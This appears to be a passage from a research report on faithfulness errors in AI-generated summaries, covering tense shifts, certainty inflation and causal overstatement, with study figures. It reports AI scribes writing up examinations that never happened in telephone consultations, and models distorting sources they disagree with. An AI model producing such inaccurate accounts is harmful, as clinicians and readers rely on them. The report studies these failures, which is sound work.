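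The usual NLI labels also fit generics badly. *Penguins Don't Fly* (2022) points out that "Penguins cannot fly" does not contradict "Birds can fly", because a generic allows exceptions, so the correct label is "neither". The paper found that NLI models make systematic errors on such pairs. The generic is the source in those pairs, whereas an inflated summary turns a count in the source into a generic in the output, so a model that does badly on the paper's pairs could still do well on inflated summaries, or the reverse.

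The nearest evidence on that direction comes from *Neither True nor False* (Nakshbandi, An and colleagues, October 2026). The paper gave seven small open models a premise with explicit counts, such as five patients who took drug A, of whom three improved and two did not. The models then judged "The patients improved after taking drug A" as true, false or neither. Under the standard linguistic account, the sentence is true if all of them improved, false if none did, and neither if only some did.

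Nakshbandi and colleagues criticize the models for answering "false" when the correct answer was "neither". A detector could make that mistake without harm, since both answers mean that the source does not support the claim. The dangerous mistake is answering "true", which the seven models did for an average of about 13% of such sentences, from 2% for Gemma 2 to 39% for Yi-1.5. They almost never accepted "All the patients improved". The models accepted the unquantified sentence more often when all but one member of the group fitted it (25%) than when about half did (9%). They also accepted sentences about actions, such as finishing a race, more often than sentences about properties, such as color (23% against 2%). Explaining the linguistic rule in the prompt reduced the average rate of "true" answers to about 5%.

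A detector that performed like this would catch most cases, but real summaries are probably harder to check. "The patients" refers to the five people in the premise, whereas a generic claim about "patients" refers to patients everywhere. The premise also states that two patients did not improve, while an abstract that reports a benefit in 58% of patients leaves readers to infer that the other 42% did not benefit.

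The survey on generics suggests a further difficulty for LLM judges. When a generic became a past-tense claim, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek reduced their ratings less than laypeople did, if at all. A judge that treats "lowered" as nearly as broad as "lowers" is unlikely to flag a summary that changes "lowered" to "lowers". But Peters and colleagues had the models rate single sentences, and a judge that sees the source and the summary side by side might do better.

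## Tense shifts and events that had not happened

A tense shift from "lowered" to "lowers" presents a past result as a general truth, which is often harmless. A shift from "plans to test" to "has tested" is rarely harmless, because it presents a plan as something that has already happened.

### What the past tense leaves open

The simple past places something before the present and leaves open whether it still holds. In *Temporal and Aspectual Entailment*, Kober, Bijl de Vroe and Steedman (2019) compare "Elizabeth went to Meryton" with "Elizabeth has gone to Meryton". Only "has gone" implies that she is there now. Likewise, "Drug A was associated with lower blood pressure in 58% of patients" describes what happened during the trial and doesn't imply that the same was true of those patients a year later.

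Scientists usually describe what they did and measured in the past tense, and use the present for established knowledge and for conclusions they are willing to generalize. If a paper concludes that "drug A lowers blood pressure", a present-tense summary is faithful to it, even if the evidence is weak. Writers also use the present tense for past events, as in the headline "Company recalls inhalers", which readers understand as a single event.

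The running example, "In a 12-week trial of 214 adults over 60, drug A is associated with lower blood pressure in 58% of patients," can be read as an account of the trial or as a claim about how patients respond today. Suppose a follow-up a year later found that everyone's blood pressure had returned to its old level. The sentence would still be true as an account of the trial, so the source entails that reading, but it would be false as a claim about patients today. The opening words about the trial favor the first reading, so an annotator could reasonably mark this version as faithful. Without those words, "Drug A is associated with lower blood pressure in 58% of patients" reads naturally only as a claim about today, and it could mislead someone who expects to take the drug for years.

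Changing past tense to present matters most when a fact can stop being true. The structure of a molecule stays the same, but bacteria become resistant and treatment guidelines change. If a 1998 report found that an antibiotic "cured 95% of infections", a summary that changes this to "cures 95% of infections" might lead a doctor to prescribe a drug that no longer works.

### A telephone call written up as an examination

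When people plan, offer, guess and complain, they often mention events that haven't happened. Two classifications of errors in dialogue summaries have a category for reporting such events as facts. *CONFIT* (2021) calls this a "Tense Error" and gives the example of "The children will go to the library" becoming "The children went to the library". *TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024) has a "Tense/Modality Error", which covers a summary saying that a judge "has allowed" students to graduate when it was only possible that the ruling would allow it. It also has a separate category for opinions stated as facts.

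Fox, Markham and colleagues report in *One note in three* (2026) that two of the three commercial scribes in the census of clinical notes documented physical examinations in telephone consultations, where none was possible. In one consultation, the doctor says they would normally examine the patient at this point but can't, yet the note has a physical-examination section describing the rash.

This borders on fabrication. The symptoms come from the conversation, so a search for invented symptoms would find nothing wrong. But the examination is invented, and it makes symptoms the patient reported look like a doctor's findings. A later doctor will give more weight to a rash that a colleague inspected than to one that a patient described, and might rule out a diagnosis on that basis.

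The census contains 42 findings of this kind. Because several search passes could report the same error, the researchers estimate that these represent about 13 distinct errors in 10 consultations. They give no rate because they had no reliable record of which other consultations were remote.

Other notes in the census changed the status of an event in different ways:

| What happened in the consultation | What the note recorded |
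|---|---|
| Reception still had to arrange an ECG, a heart tracing. | The clinic performed the ECG that day. |
| The doctor offered a choice between two antibiotics. | The doctor prescribed both. |
| The doctor proposed a thumb splint, then at once replaced it with a wrist brace. | The patient received the thumb splint. |
| The doctor asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin. | The doctor gave that advice in this consultation. |

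The ECG and antibiotic errors belong to two groups that together contain 46 findings from all three products. Of these, 44 were critical under the researchers' grading rubric, meaning the error could plausibly change treatment or safety. A patient whose note records an ECG as done might never get one. Two products made the splint error, both on the same consultation.

Language models confirmed few of the suspected cases in which a summary presented a plan or possibility as done or definite. To verify the census, two models reviewed each suspected error and were told to reject it if they could defend doing so. A third model settled disagreements. The models upheld only 4.5% of these cases, the lowest share for any category, compared with 24.6% of suspected fabrications. Fox and colleagues point out that a checker can look in the transcript to see whether a fact appears there, but has to judge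 how firm a plan was.

Many of the suspicions may have been unfounded, so the low figure doesn't prove that the panel missed real errors. Two clinicians reviewed 13 suspected errors of various kinds that the panel had rated important but rejected, and considered them all genuine. But they also accepted nearly everything else the researchers showed them, so this is weak evidence that the panel was wrong.

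### Accusations and expectations in NLI models

A support check should reject a summary that reports a planned event as having happened, but NLI models sometimes accept one. The clearest examples come from *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, an April 2026 study by De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues.

The study mainly compares what people and language models infer from a sentence. Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4o mini converted 30 sentences into statements made up of a subject, a relation and an object, and people labelled each statement as factual, deducible or wrong. In an additional analysis, the researchers used templates to turn the statements into ordinary sentences, then used DeBERTa-large-MNLI, an NLI model, to estimate whether the original sentence entailed each one. The NLI model gave high entailment scores to all three statements below, which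 people had labelled wrong.

| Original sentence | Statement the NLI model accepted |
|---|---|
| "The sales associate accused the girl of stealing." | The girl steals. |
| "The man anticipated cold weather on his trip." | The man experiences cold weather. |
| Robin, knowing that Kai wanted her to like the outfit, said she loved it. | Robin loves the outfit. |

In each original, one verb describes an event or feeling, and another ("accused", "anticipated", "said") shows that it may not be real. The NLI model seems to have matched the event without accounting for the other verb. The language models made the same mistake with the accusation and Robin's compliment, labelling both statements as factual.

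These examples show that the failure occurs, but not how often. The NLI model accepted between 0% and 86% of the statements that people had labelled as wrong, depending on the set of sentences and the model that wrote the statements. With only 30 sentences, each group had few wrong statements, and some were broken fragments such as "Bar is at". The analysis also covered only one general-purpose NLI model. The test gives little evidence about tense because the researchers had told the language models to write every statement in the present tense. A real summary would be more likely to use "The girl stole".

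### "Was building" and "built"

Ma and Miyao (2026), in *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models*, ran a more controlled test of unfinished events. If athletes were running, they ran, because running for any length of time counts as having run. But a carpenter who was building a gazebo may never have built one. The researchers wrote 400 pairs of sentences based on this difference and asked seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether the second sentence was true, false or unknown given the first.

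A model given only the sentence "The carpenter was building a gazebo" should answer "unknown" to "The carpenter built a gazebo." Six of the seven models answered "true" for at least 94% of such pairs, and the seventh, Qwen2.5, did so for 53%. Even when the text included a storm that had destroyed the frame before the roof was on, the models answered "true" for 46% to 75% of pairs. In a summary, the same mistake would turn "The company was enrolling 300 patients" into "The company enrolled 300 patients".

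Changing the prompt mostly replaced one error with another. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 to imagine three ways the event might have been interrupted, it stopped assuming that carpenters had finished their gazebos. But it also stopped accepting that athletes who were running had run, and its accuracy on those pairs fell from 98% to 0%. Larger models did much better without special prompting. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 answered correctly for 91% of the unfinished events. Current models are more capable still, so the high error rates apply mainly to small, inexpensive checkers. The answers counted as correct come from linguistic theory, and ordinary readers might more readily assume that the carpenter finished.

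An older result suggests why small models find tense difficult. Kober and colleagues built 11,138 pairs of short sentences that differ in tense and aspect, such as "John is visiting London" and "John has arrived in London". None of the seven models they tested beat a rule that always gave the most common answer for each combination of tenses. The models relied on how similar the sentences were, and sentences about the same event are similar whether or not it has happened. The two annotators initially disagreed on almost 20% of the pairs, so some of the difficulty lies in the language itself.

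### Detectors on real summaries

Tang and colleagues come closest to testing hallucination detectors directly. Linguists marked the errors in summaries of interviews and city council meetings, and the researchers measured what share of each type of error several detectors found. All the detectors except GPT-3.5 Turbo did fairly well on information from outside the source; GPT-3.5 Turbo found only about half of it. For every other type, including tense errors and opinions stated as facts, the specialized detectors SummaC, AlignScore and QAFactEval found far more errors than the LLM judges did.

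This doesn't show that the specialized detectors respond to tense. A detector can find more errors by flagging more sentences, and it may flag a sentence for an unrelated reason. GPT-4 found fewer errors than the specialized detectors but had the best balanced accuracy in most settings. The judges are also several generations old. None of these studies isolates the change from "was" to "is" in a reported finding, or tests HHEM or MiniCheck on either kind of tense shift.

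### Comparing time and status

An evaluator could look for these changes directly. For each claim in the output, a model finds the passage in the source about the same event. It then labels the time (past, present or future) and the status (done, ongoing, planned or alleged) in each text separately, and the evaluator compares the labels. Suppose the source is this invented text:

> In a 12-week trial, drug A was associated with lower blood pressure in 58% of patients. The company is enrolling 300 younger adults in a second trial and plans to apply for approval in March. A former employee alleges that the company concealed two falls.

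The summary reads:

> Drug A is associated with lower blood pressure in 58% of patients. The company has enrolled 300 younger adults in a second trial and intends to seek approval in March. It concealed two falls.

| Event | Source | Summary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower blood pressure | Past, done | Present, ongoing | Flag |
| Enrolling 300 adults | Present, ongoing | Past, done | Flag |
| Applying for approval | Future, planned | Future, planned | Pass |
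| Concealing two falls | Past, alleged by a former employee | Past, done | Flag |

The labels have to follow the meaning, not just the verb form. If the summary had kept "In a 12-week trial", the blood pressure claim would count as past despite the verb "is". A change from "were running" to "ran" should also pass. For the telephone consultation, the labels would need to record the source of each claim, because the summary presents a rash the patient reported as one the doctor observed.

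The check depends on accurate labels, and models have struggled with similar tasks. In early experiments, De Santis and colleagues found that various models were only about 65% accurate at deciding whether a text asserted a statement embedded in a longer statement. *MAVEN-Fact* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024) labels the status of 112,276 events, of which about 94% had definitely happened. GPT-4 had an F1 of 94.5% on events that had happened, but only 49.8% on those that were merely possible. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide, since a model that labelled every event "done" would be right about 94% of the time but miss every plan.

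Checking an allegation also requires working out who is making the claim. In *Zero-Shot Belief* (2025), Murzaku and Rambow use the example "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers". The company presents the phasing-out as true, but the author only reports what the company said. The best F1 was 78.9% for the author's own commitments and 25.3% for those of people or organizations in the text. The second figure probably overstates the difficulty for this check, because many errors involved naming the source or finding the event. But some were wrong labels, such as treating the purchase in "Mary offered to buy an apple" as real or probable.

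Labelling errors can cause false alarms or hide a distortion. If a model labels 90% of claims correctly and its errors are independent, it will label an unchanged claim correctly in both the source and the summary 81% of the time. A faithful summary with ten claims would then usually get at least one false flag. A model that makes the same mistake in both texts raises fewer false alarms, but if it reads "accused of stealing" as "stole", it will give the source and the distorted summary the same label and miss the distortion. An evaluator should therefore first test the labelling model on accusations, plans and unfinished events whose status is already known.

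## Certainty inflation

A summary that reports a plan as done misstates whether an event took place. A summary can also describe the event correctly but make the writer sound more certain about it, as when it drops "may" from the running example's warning about falls.

### How a text shows its certainty

A hedge is a word or phrase, such as "may", that weakens a writer's commitment to a claim. Writers can also show doubt by choosing a cautious verb, attributing the claim to someone else, or stating a limit of the evidence.

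| Signal | With doubt | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Modal verb | The drug may raise the risk of falls. | The drug raises the risk of falls. |
| Adverb | The drug probably raises the risk of falls. | The drug raises the risk of falls. |
| Reporting verb | The trial suggests that the drug raises the risk of falls. | The trial proves that the drug raises the risk of falls. |
| Attribution | According to one doctor, the drug raises the risk of falls. | The drug raises the risk of falls. |
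| Stated limit | More patients fell on the drug, but the trial was too small to rule out chance. | More patients fell on the drug. |

Small differences in hedging can matter a great deal. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) gives the example of legal documents, where "might have known" and "probably knew" carry different weight as evidence.

Some of these words form a scale. *Ordinal Common-sense Inference* (2016) uses one from the linguist Laurence Horn that runs from "certain" through "likely" to "possible". Whatever is certain is also likely and possible, but something possible need not be likely. A support check can therefore reject a summary that moves up the scale but not one that moves down, because "raises" entails "may raise". Moving down, or certainty deflation, can also do harm, since a patient might ignore a warning that a summary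 has softened.

A claim can also become stronger without losing a hedge. In an example from *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a model paraphrases "We show" as "Our analysis proves". An evaluator who only counted missing hedges would overlook this.

### Sounding sure and being right

A summary inflates certainty when it states a claim with more confidence than its source does, whether or not the claim is true. This differs from overclaiming, which *RIGOURATE* (2026) defines as wording a claim more strongly than the paper's own evidence supports. A summary that faithfully repeats an overclaim does not inflate certainty.

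Preserving a source's certainty also differs from calibration. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. A summarizer's job is to pass on the source's confidence, even when that confidence is too high.

A model's own hedges are not a dependable guide to its confidence either. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) had 13 models answer questions from 11 datasets. They estimated a model's confidence in each sentence by sampling more answers and taking the share that did not contradict the sentence. They then averaged these estimates over all sentences containing a given hedge, such as "I think".

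On new questions from the same dataset, these averages differed from the model's actual confidence by 0.08 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. On questions from other datasets, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. The models ranked their hedges fairly consistently across datasets, but much of that consistency came from counting sentences with no hedge as a category. Without this category, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. The study covered answers to questions, not summaries, but a reader would learn little about the source or the model from a "may" that the model adds to a summary.

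### Why scoring one text at a time fails

Belem and colleagues measured how often language models change the certainty of a text they are rewriting. Let c(x) be the certainty that a text x expresses, from 0 to 1. For an original text x_o and a model's version x_M, the difference is:

δ = c(x_M) − c(x_o)

Certainty distortion is the share of pairs in which δ is not zero. It has an upward part, where δ is positive, and a downward part, where δ is negative. If a model rewrites ten sentences, making three more certain and one less certain, its distortion rate is 40%, with 30% upward and 10% downward.

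The obvious way to find δ is to score the certainty of each text separately and subtract. Earlier researchers had trained versions of BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to give these scores. Belem's team tested them on scientific findings that it had edited to sound more or less certain. One of these estimators, whose differences could range from −2 to 2, clearly detected the loss of certainty, with a median change of −1.03. For findings edited to sound more certain, the median change was only 0.04.

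The estimators had saturated, with most of the original sentences already scoring near the top of the scale. One estimator gave a finding worded with "suggested" a certainty score of 0.997, which rose only to 0.999 when the wording was changed to "strongly support". GPT-5.4-nano, a newer model, also often gave both versions the same number when prompted for a score between 0 and 1. A score for one text has no reference point, so the researchers decided to estimate δ directly by comparing the two texts.

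Their judge is GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers label the two texts "Text A" and "Text B", without indicating which is the original, and the judge reasons about the signs of certainty in each. It then chooses one of five answers, from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle. The researchers run each comparison twice, swapping the order of the texts, because the order can affect a judge's choice. If the judge picks the same text both times but with different strength, they keep the weaker answer. If it picks different texts, they count the pair as a tie.

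An early version of the judge, which could answer only A, B or tie, did well on changes the researchers had planted. The table shows its verdicts on 100 pairs of each kind.

| Planted change | Judged more certain | Judged less certain | Tie | Verdict depended on order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More certain | 91 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Less certain | 0 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| None | 9 | 4 | 62 | 25 |

In the last row, the judge reported a change in 13 of 100 pairs that were supposed to have none, with more increases in certainty than decreases. Some of these changes may have been real, since language models wrote the edited versions and three of the researchers agreed poorly on which pairs in this group were equal. But a distortion rate of around 13% in the results below could be mostly noise.

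The team also compared the final judge with people. It recruited 138 Americans with at least an undergraduate degree, excluded nine who failed quality checks, and had the other 129 assess 20 pairs each from a set of 240. Agreement between annotators was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers measured how closely each annotator's ranking of the pairs matched the average of the other annotators. The mean correlation was 0.34, compared with 0.47 for the judge. The best BERT-based estimator scored about 0.16 lower than the judge.

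The judge therefore predicts the average reader's view better than one randomly chosen person would, which is a modest standard when people disagree this much. The pairs were all scientific findings, so the study does not show how well the judge agrees with people about medical text.

### How often models change the certainty

The main experiments used 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen because they expressed uncertainty. Five models paraphrased all the findings and X-ray sentences. They also rewrote the findings for *The New York Times* and simplified the X-ray sentences for patients. The table gives the share of outputs in which certainty changed in either direction.

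| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

The study's main figure, that distortion affects up to 75% of outputs, comes from its news results. Most of these changes were slight. When Belem and colleagues counted only pairs in which the judge found one text "clearly" more certain, the rates for news fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%. Under the original count, journalists' reports of the same findings had a rate of 23.9%, well below that of any model. The comparison is loose because the journalists had more context and different instructions.

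Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. On the scientific findings, the exceptions were GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3, which raised and lowered certainty about equally often. On the X-ray sentences, Llama 3.3 lowered certainty more often than it raised it.

Some imbalance would be expected if most sources were tentative, because a tentative sentence can gain more certainty than it can lose. To check this, the researchers ranked the sources by certainty and compared the bottom and top quarters. Four of the five models raised certainty in 50% to 75% of the most tentative findings but lowered it in only 20% to 50% of the most confident ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also strengthened about 20% of findings that were already confident.

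Models changed X-ray sentences less than scientific findings. Belem and colleagues suggest that models may have been trained on similar scientific claims and reuse familiar wording, but have no prior information about a particular patient's lungs. A simpler explanation is that the prompts differed. The prompt for paraphrasing science included an instruction to avoid copying phrases from the source, which pushes models to replace words like "may" or "suggest". The prompt for paraphrasing X-ray sentences had no such instruction, and the one for simplifying them required models to preserve all clinical information.

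### Larger models and longer texts

Belem and colleagues also ran larger models from three of the families on two of the tasks. Subtracting the upward rate from the total gives the downward rate, which shows a difference between families that is not visible in the totals.

| Model | News: raised | News: lowered | X-ray paraphrase: raised | X-ray paraphrase: lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 23.2% | 21.1% | 20.8% | 5.0% |
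| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.1% | 24.4% | 9.8% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% | 19.9% | 9.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 26.7% | 11.4% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6% | 26.7% | 14.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

Larger Claude models inflated the certainty of news stories less than smaller ones did, but the larger Gemini model inflated it about as much as the smaller one. GPT-5.4 lowered certainty twice as often as it raised it, so a support check would, by design, have no grounds to reject most of its distortions of these stories. On X-ray sentences the same model mostly raised certainty, so a model's tendency on one task does not predict its tendency on another. The experiments ran from March to May 2026, before the release of today's strongest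 models.

People usually summarize texts longer than a sentence, so the researchers also had models paraphrase and summarize 500 whole abstracts. The judge matched claims that appeared in both texts, then compared their certainty. Between 15.0% and 24.8% of the matched claims changed in certainty, a smaller share than in the single sentences, but increases were 3.1 to 11.3 times as common as decreases. For 800 full X-ray findings sections, only 2% to 5% of sentences changed. People did not check the judge's verdicts on these longer texts, and the researchers describe the results as initial evidence.

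### Paraphrasing a paraphrase

A claim may pass through several models before anyone reads it. One might condense a report, another put the result into an email, and a third summarize the thread. To imitate this, Belem and colleagues had each model repeatedly paraphrase its own output to produce five versions, then compared each version with the original.

Most of the distortion in scientific findings appeared in the first version, but inflation in X-ray sentences kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the X-ray sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while the share with lowered certainty stayed nearly flat for every model. In one chain of paraphrases, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". Each step looks small, so a check that compares each version only with the previous one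 might pass the whole chain. Comparing the last version with the original would show the full change.

The X-ray sentences contained about three times as many hedges per 100 words as the scientific findings, so the models had more hedges to remove. The difference is partly because the researchers chose half of the X-ray sentences for their uncertainty.

### Instructions and temperature

Belem and colleagues cumulatively added three instructions to the prompts for scientific findings: to preserve the meaning of the original, not to hallucinate, and to preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news.

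The first two instructions reduced increases and decreases in certainty about equally, so the upward bias remained. Only the instruction about certainty brought them roughly into balance, but about 40% of the rewrites still had the wrong level of certainty. A developer who looked only at the average change, which was near zero, might conclude that the problem was solved, but opposite errors don't cancel out for someone reading a single rewrite.

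These results are hard to reconcile with Peters and Chin-Yee's study of scope, in which asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion. However, the models in that study responded in different directions, while Belem's team reports averages over five models. Belem's team also did not test "do not hallucinate" alone, so the instruction to preserve meaning may account for most of the effect. Neither study found that a general request for accuracy removes the bias.

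The two studies' findings on temperature also conflict. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer generalized conclusions at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues compared a temperature of 1 with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word. Greedy decoding increased certainty distortion by 9% to 20%, and most of the additional changes were toward greater certainty.

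Both results could be right, because the studies measured different things. Peters and Chin-Yee coded grammatical form. By their definitions, "These results suggest that patients benefit" is a generalization despite its hedge, while "The drug definitely helped these 214 patients" is not one despite its confidence. A change of temperature could therefore reduce generalizations and increase certainty in the same set of summaries.

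The tasks also differed. A model that summarizes an abstract can reuse the source's wording, and at a low temperature it may stay close to the original past tense. A model told to avoid copying has to replace "suggest", and its most probable choice may be a stock verb such as "demonstrates". Nobody seems to have tested this explanation. The studies also used different models and compared different temperatures, so neither result justifies a general rule about which temperature is safer.

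### Why certainty rises

Shortening accounts for some of the inflation, since hedges are easy to cut. Belem and colleagues found that shorter outputs were more likely to sound more certain. But several models still raised certainty in about 45% to 55% of the news rewrites that were within one word of the original's length.

Genre conventions probably also contribute. Science journalism favors confident openings, and the models imitated them. One paper said that its studies "provide evidence" for a way of regrowing tissue, but Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that scientists "have discovered" it. Imitation fits the higher rates for news, but it cannot explain why plain paraphrases also gained certainty.

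A model might also strengthen claims it agrees with. The researchers tested this by asking models how much they agreed with each scientific finding and comparing the answers with the changes in certainty. The correlation was about −0.1, so agreement explained almost none of the variation in those changes.

Belief does matter when a source contradicts something a model is confident about. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for the central claim, which models tended to agree with in one version and disagree with in the other. When asked only to summarize, every model was less faithful to the version it disagreed with, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. One kind of unfaithfulness was certainty deflation, such as changing "confirmed" to "claims". The gap was near zero on contested questions where models had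 no firm belief. These results are compatible with Belem's study because the findings in that study were mostly ordinary research results, which a model has little reason to disagree with.

Preference training, which Peters and Chin-Yee also suggested as a cause of overgeneralizing, is harder to assess. In this training, a model learns to produce the kind of answer that human raters or another model preferred. Belem and colleagues cite research which found that models came to favor confident phrases after such training and that the preference data penalized expressions of uncertainty, but that research examined question answering, not rewriting.

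Zahraei and colleagues show that preference training can make summaries less faithful. They tested the open model Tulu 3 70B before and after direct preference optimization, a common form of this training. On safety-related documents that contradicted the model's beliefs, the rate of faithful summaries fell from 90.9% to 36.3%. The main change was a rise in summaries that reported the opposite of the source, from 6.2% to 46.9%. That is a much cruder error than dropping a "may". Preference training remains a plausible cause of certainty inflation, but there is no direct evidence for it yet. Running Belem's rewriting tasks on the same two versions of Tulu 3 would test it directly.

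### Whether detectors notice a lost hedge

No one appears to have published a test of whether NLI models, MiniCheck or HHEM flag a summary that drops a hedge from its source. Related experiments suggest they would miss some of these summaries.

Verbs such as "believe" and "suggest" report a claim without guaranteeing that it is true. According to *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), Ross and Pavlick tested such verbs in 2019 with 1,500 sentence pairs and found that both people and BERT tended to treat the reported claim as true. When a text says someone "believed that something happened", readers often conclude that it did, which is the same kind of mistake as reading an accusation as a fact. A detector trained on people's labels could learn this tendency.

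Detectors could learn the difference from better examples. In *Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality* (2021), BERT reached 100% accuracy on pairs with such verbs after training on similar pairs. The sentences were all artificial, so the result shows that a small model can learn the rule but not that it would apply the rule to real summaries.

Even a careful labeling scheme may not count overstatement as a failure. *Understanding before verifying* (2026), which is about checking whether papers describe their citations correctly, uses a six-part scale on which overstated strength is "partially supported", a minor error. If the designers of a yes-or-no detector count partial support as support, dropping a "may" from a claim counts as an acceptable change.

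A more basic problem is that a detector based on the usual measure of similarity in meaning would hardly register a change in certainty. When Belem's team edited findings to sound more or less certain, the typical edit changed only two to four words, and that measure stayed close to its maximum of 1.

A detector's score could also drop after a hedge is deleted simply because the wording changed. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) found that SummaC and AlignScore react too strongly to harmless edits, and that some detectors' scores change more after superficial edits than after real corrections. A fair test would therefore compare the effect of deleting the hedge with that of a harmless edit of the same size. MiniCheck's scores, by contrast, changed very little in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) when the researchers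 reworded summaries without changing their meaning. That stability is useful, but a detector whose scores barely change after small edits might also miss the deletion of "may".

Huang and Lane tested GPT-5-mini as a judge by asking it to mark unsupported passages, and it missed 2,524 of the 10,066 that people had marked. Another model sorted the misses and attributed 64% to mistakes by the human labelers. The largest group of the remaining misses, about two fifths, was overgeneralizations, a category that covers overstated certainty as well as scope. Huang and Lane do not report how many overgeneralizations the judge caught, so its miss rate for them is unknown.

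Judges do better when prompted to assess the strength of a claim. In *ScientistCrew* (2026), an AI system for writing and checking papers, a claim auditor checked for statements that went beyond their evidence. The researchers planted several, including one that described a mechanism as confirmed although the paper had never measured it. The auditor caught all of them in each of three runs and raised only two flags on unaltered claims. These planted errors were larger than a missing "may", but Belem's judge also identified 91 of 100 planted increases in certainty when asked which of two texts sounded more certain, and most of those increases changed only a few words.

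## Stronger causal claims and misleading order

A summary that drops a hedge states a claim more firmly than its source does. A summary can also misrepresent how the facts in its source are related. It can do this explicitly, by changing "was associated with" to "lowered", or implicitly, by putting true statements in a misleading order.

### Why an association does not entail a cause

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) gives three explanations for a correlation between drinking wine and a disease. Wine might raise the risk of the disease, the disease might make people drink more wine, or wine drinkers might have something else in common that raises their risk. "Wine is associated with the disease" is true in all three cases, but "wine raises the risk of the disease" is true only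 in the first.

A percentage on its own says even less. In an example from Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, 40 of 100 patients recover after taking a pill and 40 of 100 recover without it. The usual measure of the relation is the difference between the two rates:

ΔP = P(recovery with the pill) − P(recovery without the pill) = 0.40 − 0.40 = 0

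"Forty percent of patients recovered on the pill" can be true even if the pill did nothing. The running example reports lower blood pressure in 58% of patients on drug A but mentions no comparison group, so readers can't calculate ΔP, the difference between the rates with and without the drug.

Some sources justify the stronger verb. If the text had described random assignment and a larger drop on drug A than on a placebo, "lowered" would be a fair summary, even if the sentence with the results said "was associated with". A detector that compared the claim with only that sentence would wrongly flag it.

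### Words that state a cause

Writers can claim a cause without using the word "cause". *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) counts "increase", "make", "lead to", "contribute to" and "effective in" as causal language. Most of these are shorter than "was associated with", so a writer who is shortening a text will tend to use them. Nouns can also make causal claims. "Falls are a side effect of drug A" has no causal verb, but a side effect of a drug is, by definition, caused by the drug.

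Gershman, Ullman and Goldwater (2023), in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, found that people who read "X is associated with an increased risk of Y" took it to imply that X causes Y. A faithful summary can therefore leave readers with the same false belief as one that changes "is associated with" to "causes", and the change may affect casual readers less than the difference in meaning suggests. It matters more to careful readers, who lose the only sign that the evidence was weaker.

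The source may already contain the causal claim. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* found causal claims in 31.0% of 81,132 conclusions from observational studies. If an abstract uses "was associated with" in its results and "lowers" in its conclusion, a summary that repeats "lowers" is faithful, and a detector should pass it.

### From press releases to language models

Researchers measured how science news strengthens causal claims long before chatbots. Sumner's team compared 462 press releases from leading British universities in 2011 with the journal articles behind them and with 668 news stories. For observational studies, the team rated each main claim on a seven-point scale whose upper steps are "associated with", "linked to", "might increase", "can increase" and "increases".

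In 33% of the press releases, the main claim was stronger than the article's. News stories exaggerated in 81% of cases when the press release had done so, and in 18% when it had not. Some of these changes are what this report calls certainty inflation, because the scale also counts a step from "might increase" to "increases".

The 81% and 18% show an association and don't prove that press releases cause exaggerated news. A later randomized trial, *Claims of causality in health news*, tested this by suggesting changes to make the causal wording of press releases match the evidence. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of cases with suggestions about the headline and 52% without. For the main claims in the stories, the difference was not significant. The comparison includes press officers who declined the suggestions, so it probably understates the effect of the wording itself, but the result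 is far more modest than the earlier figures would suggest.

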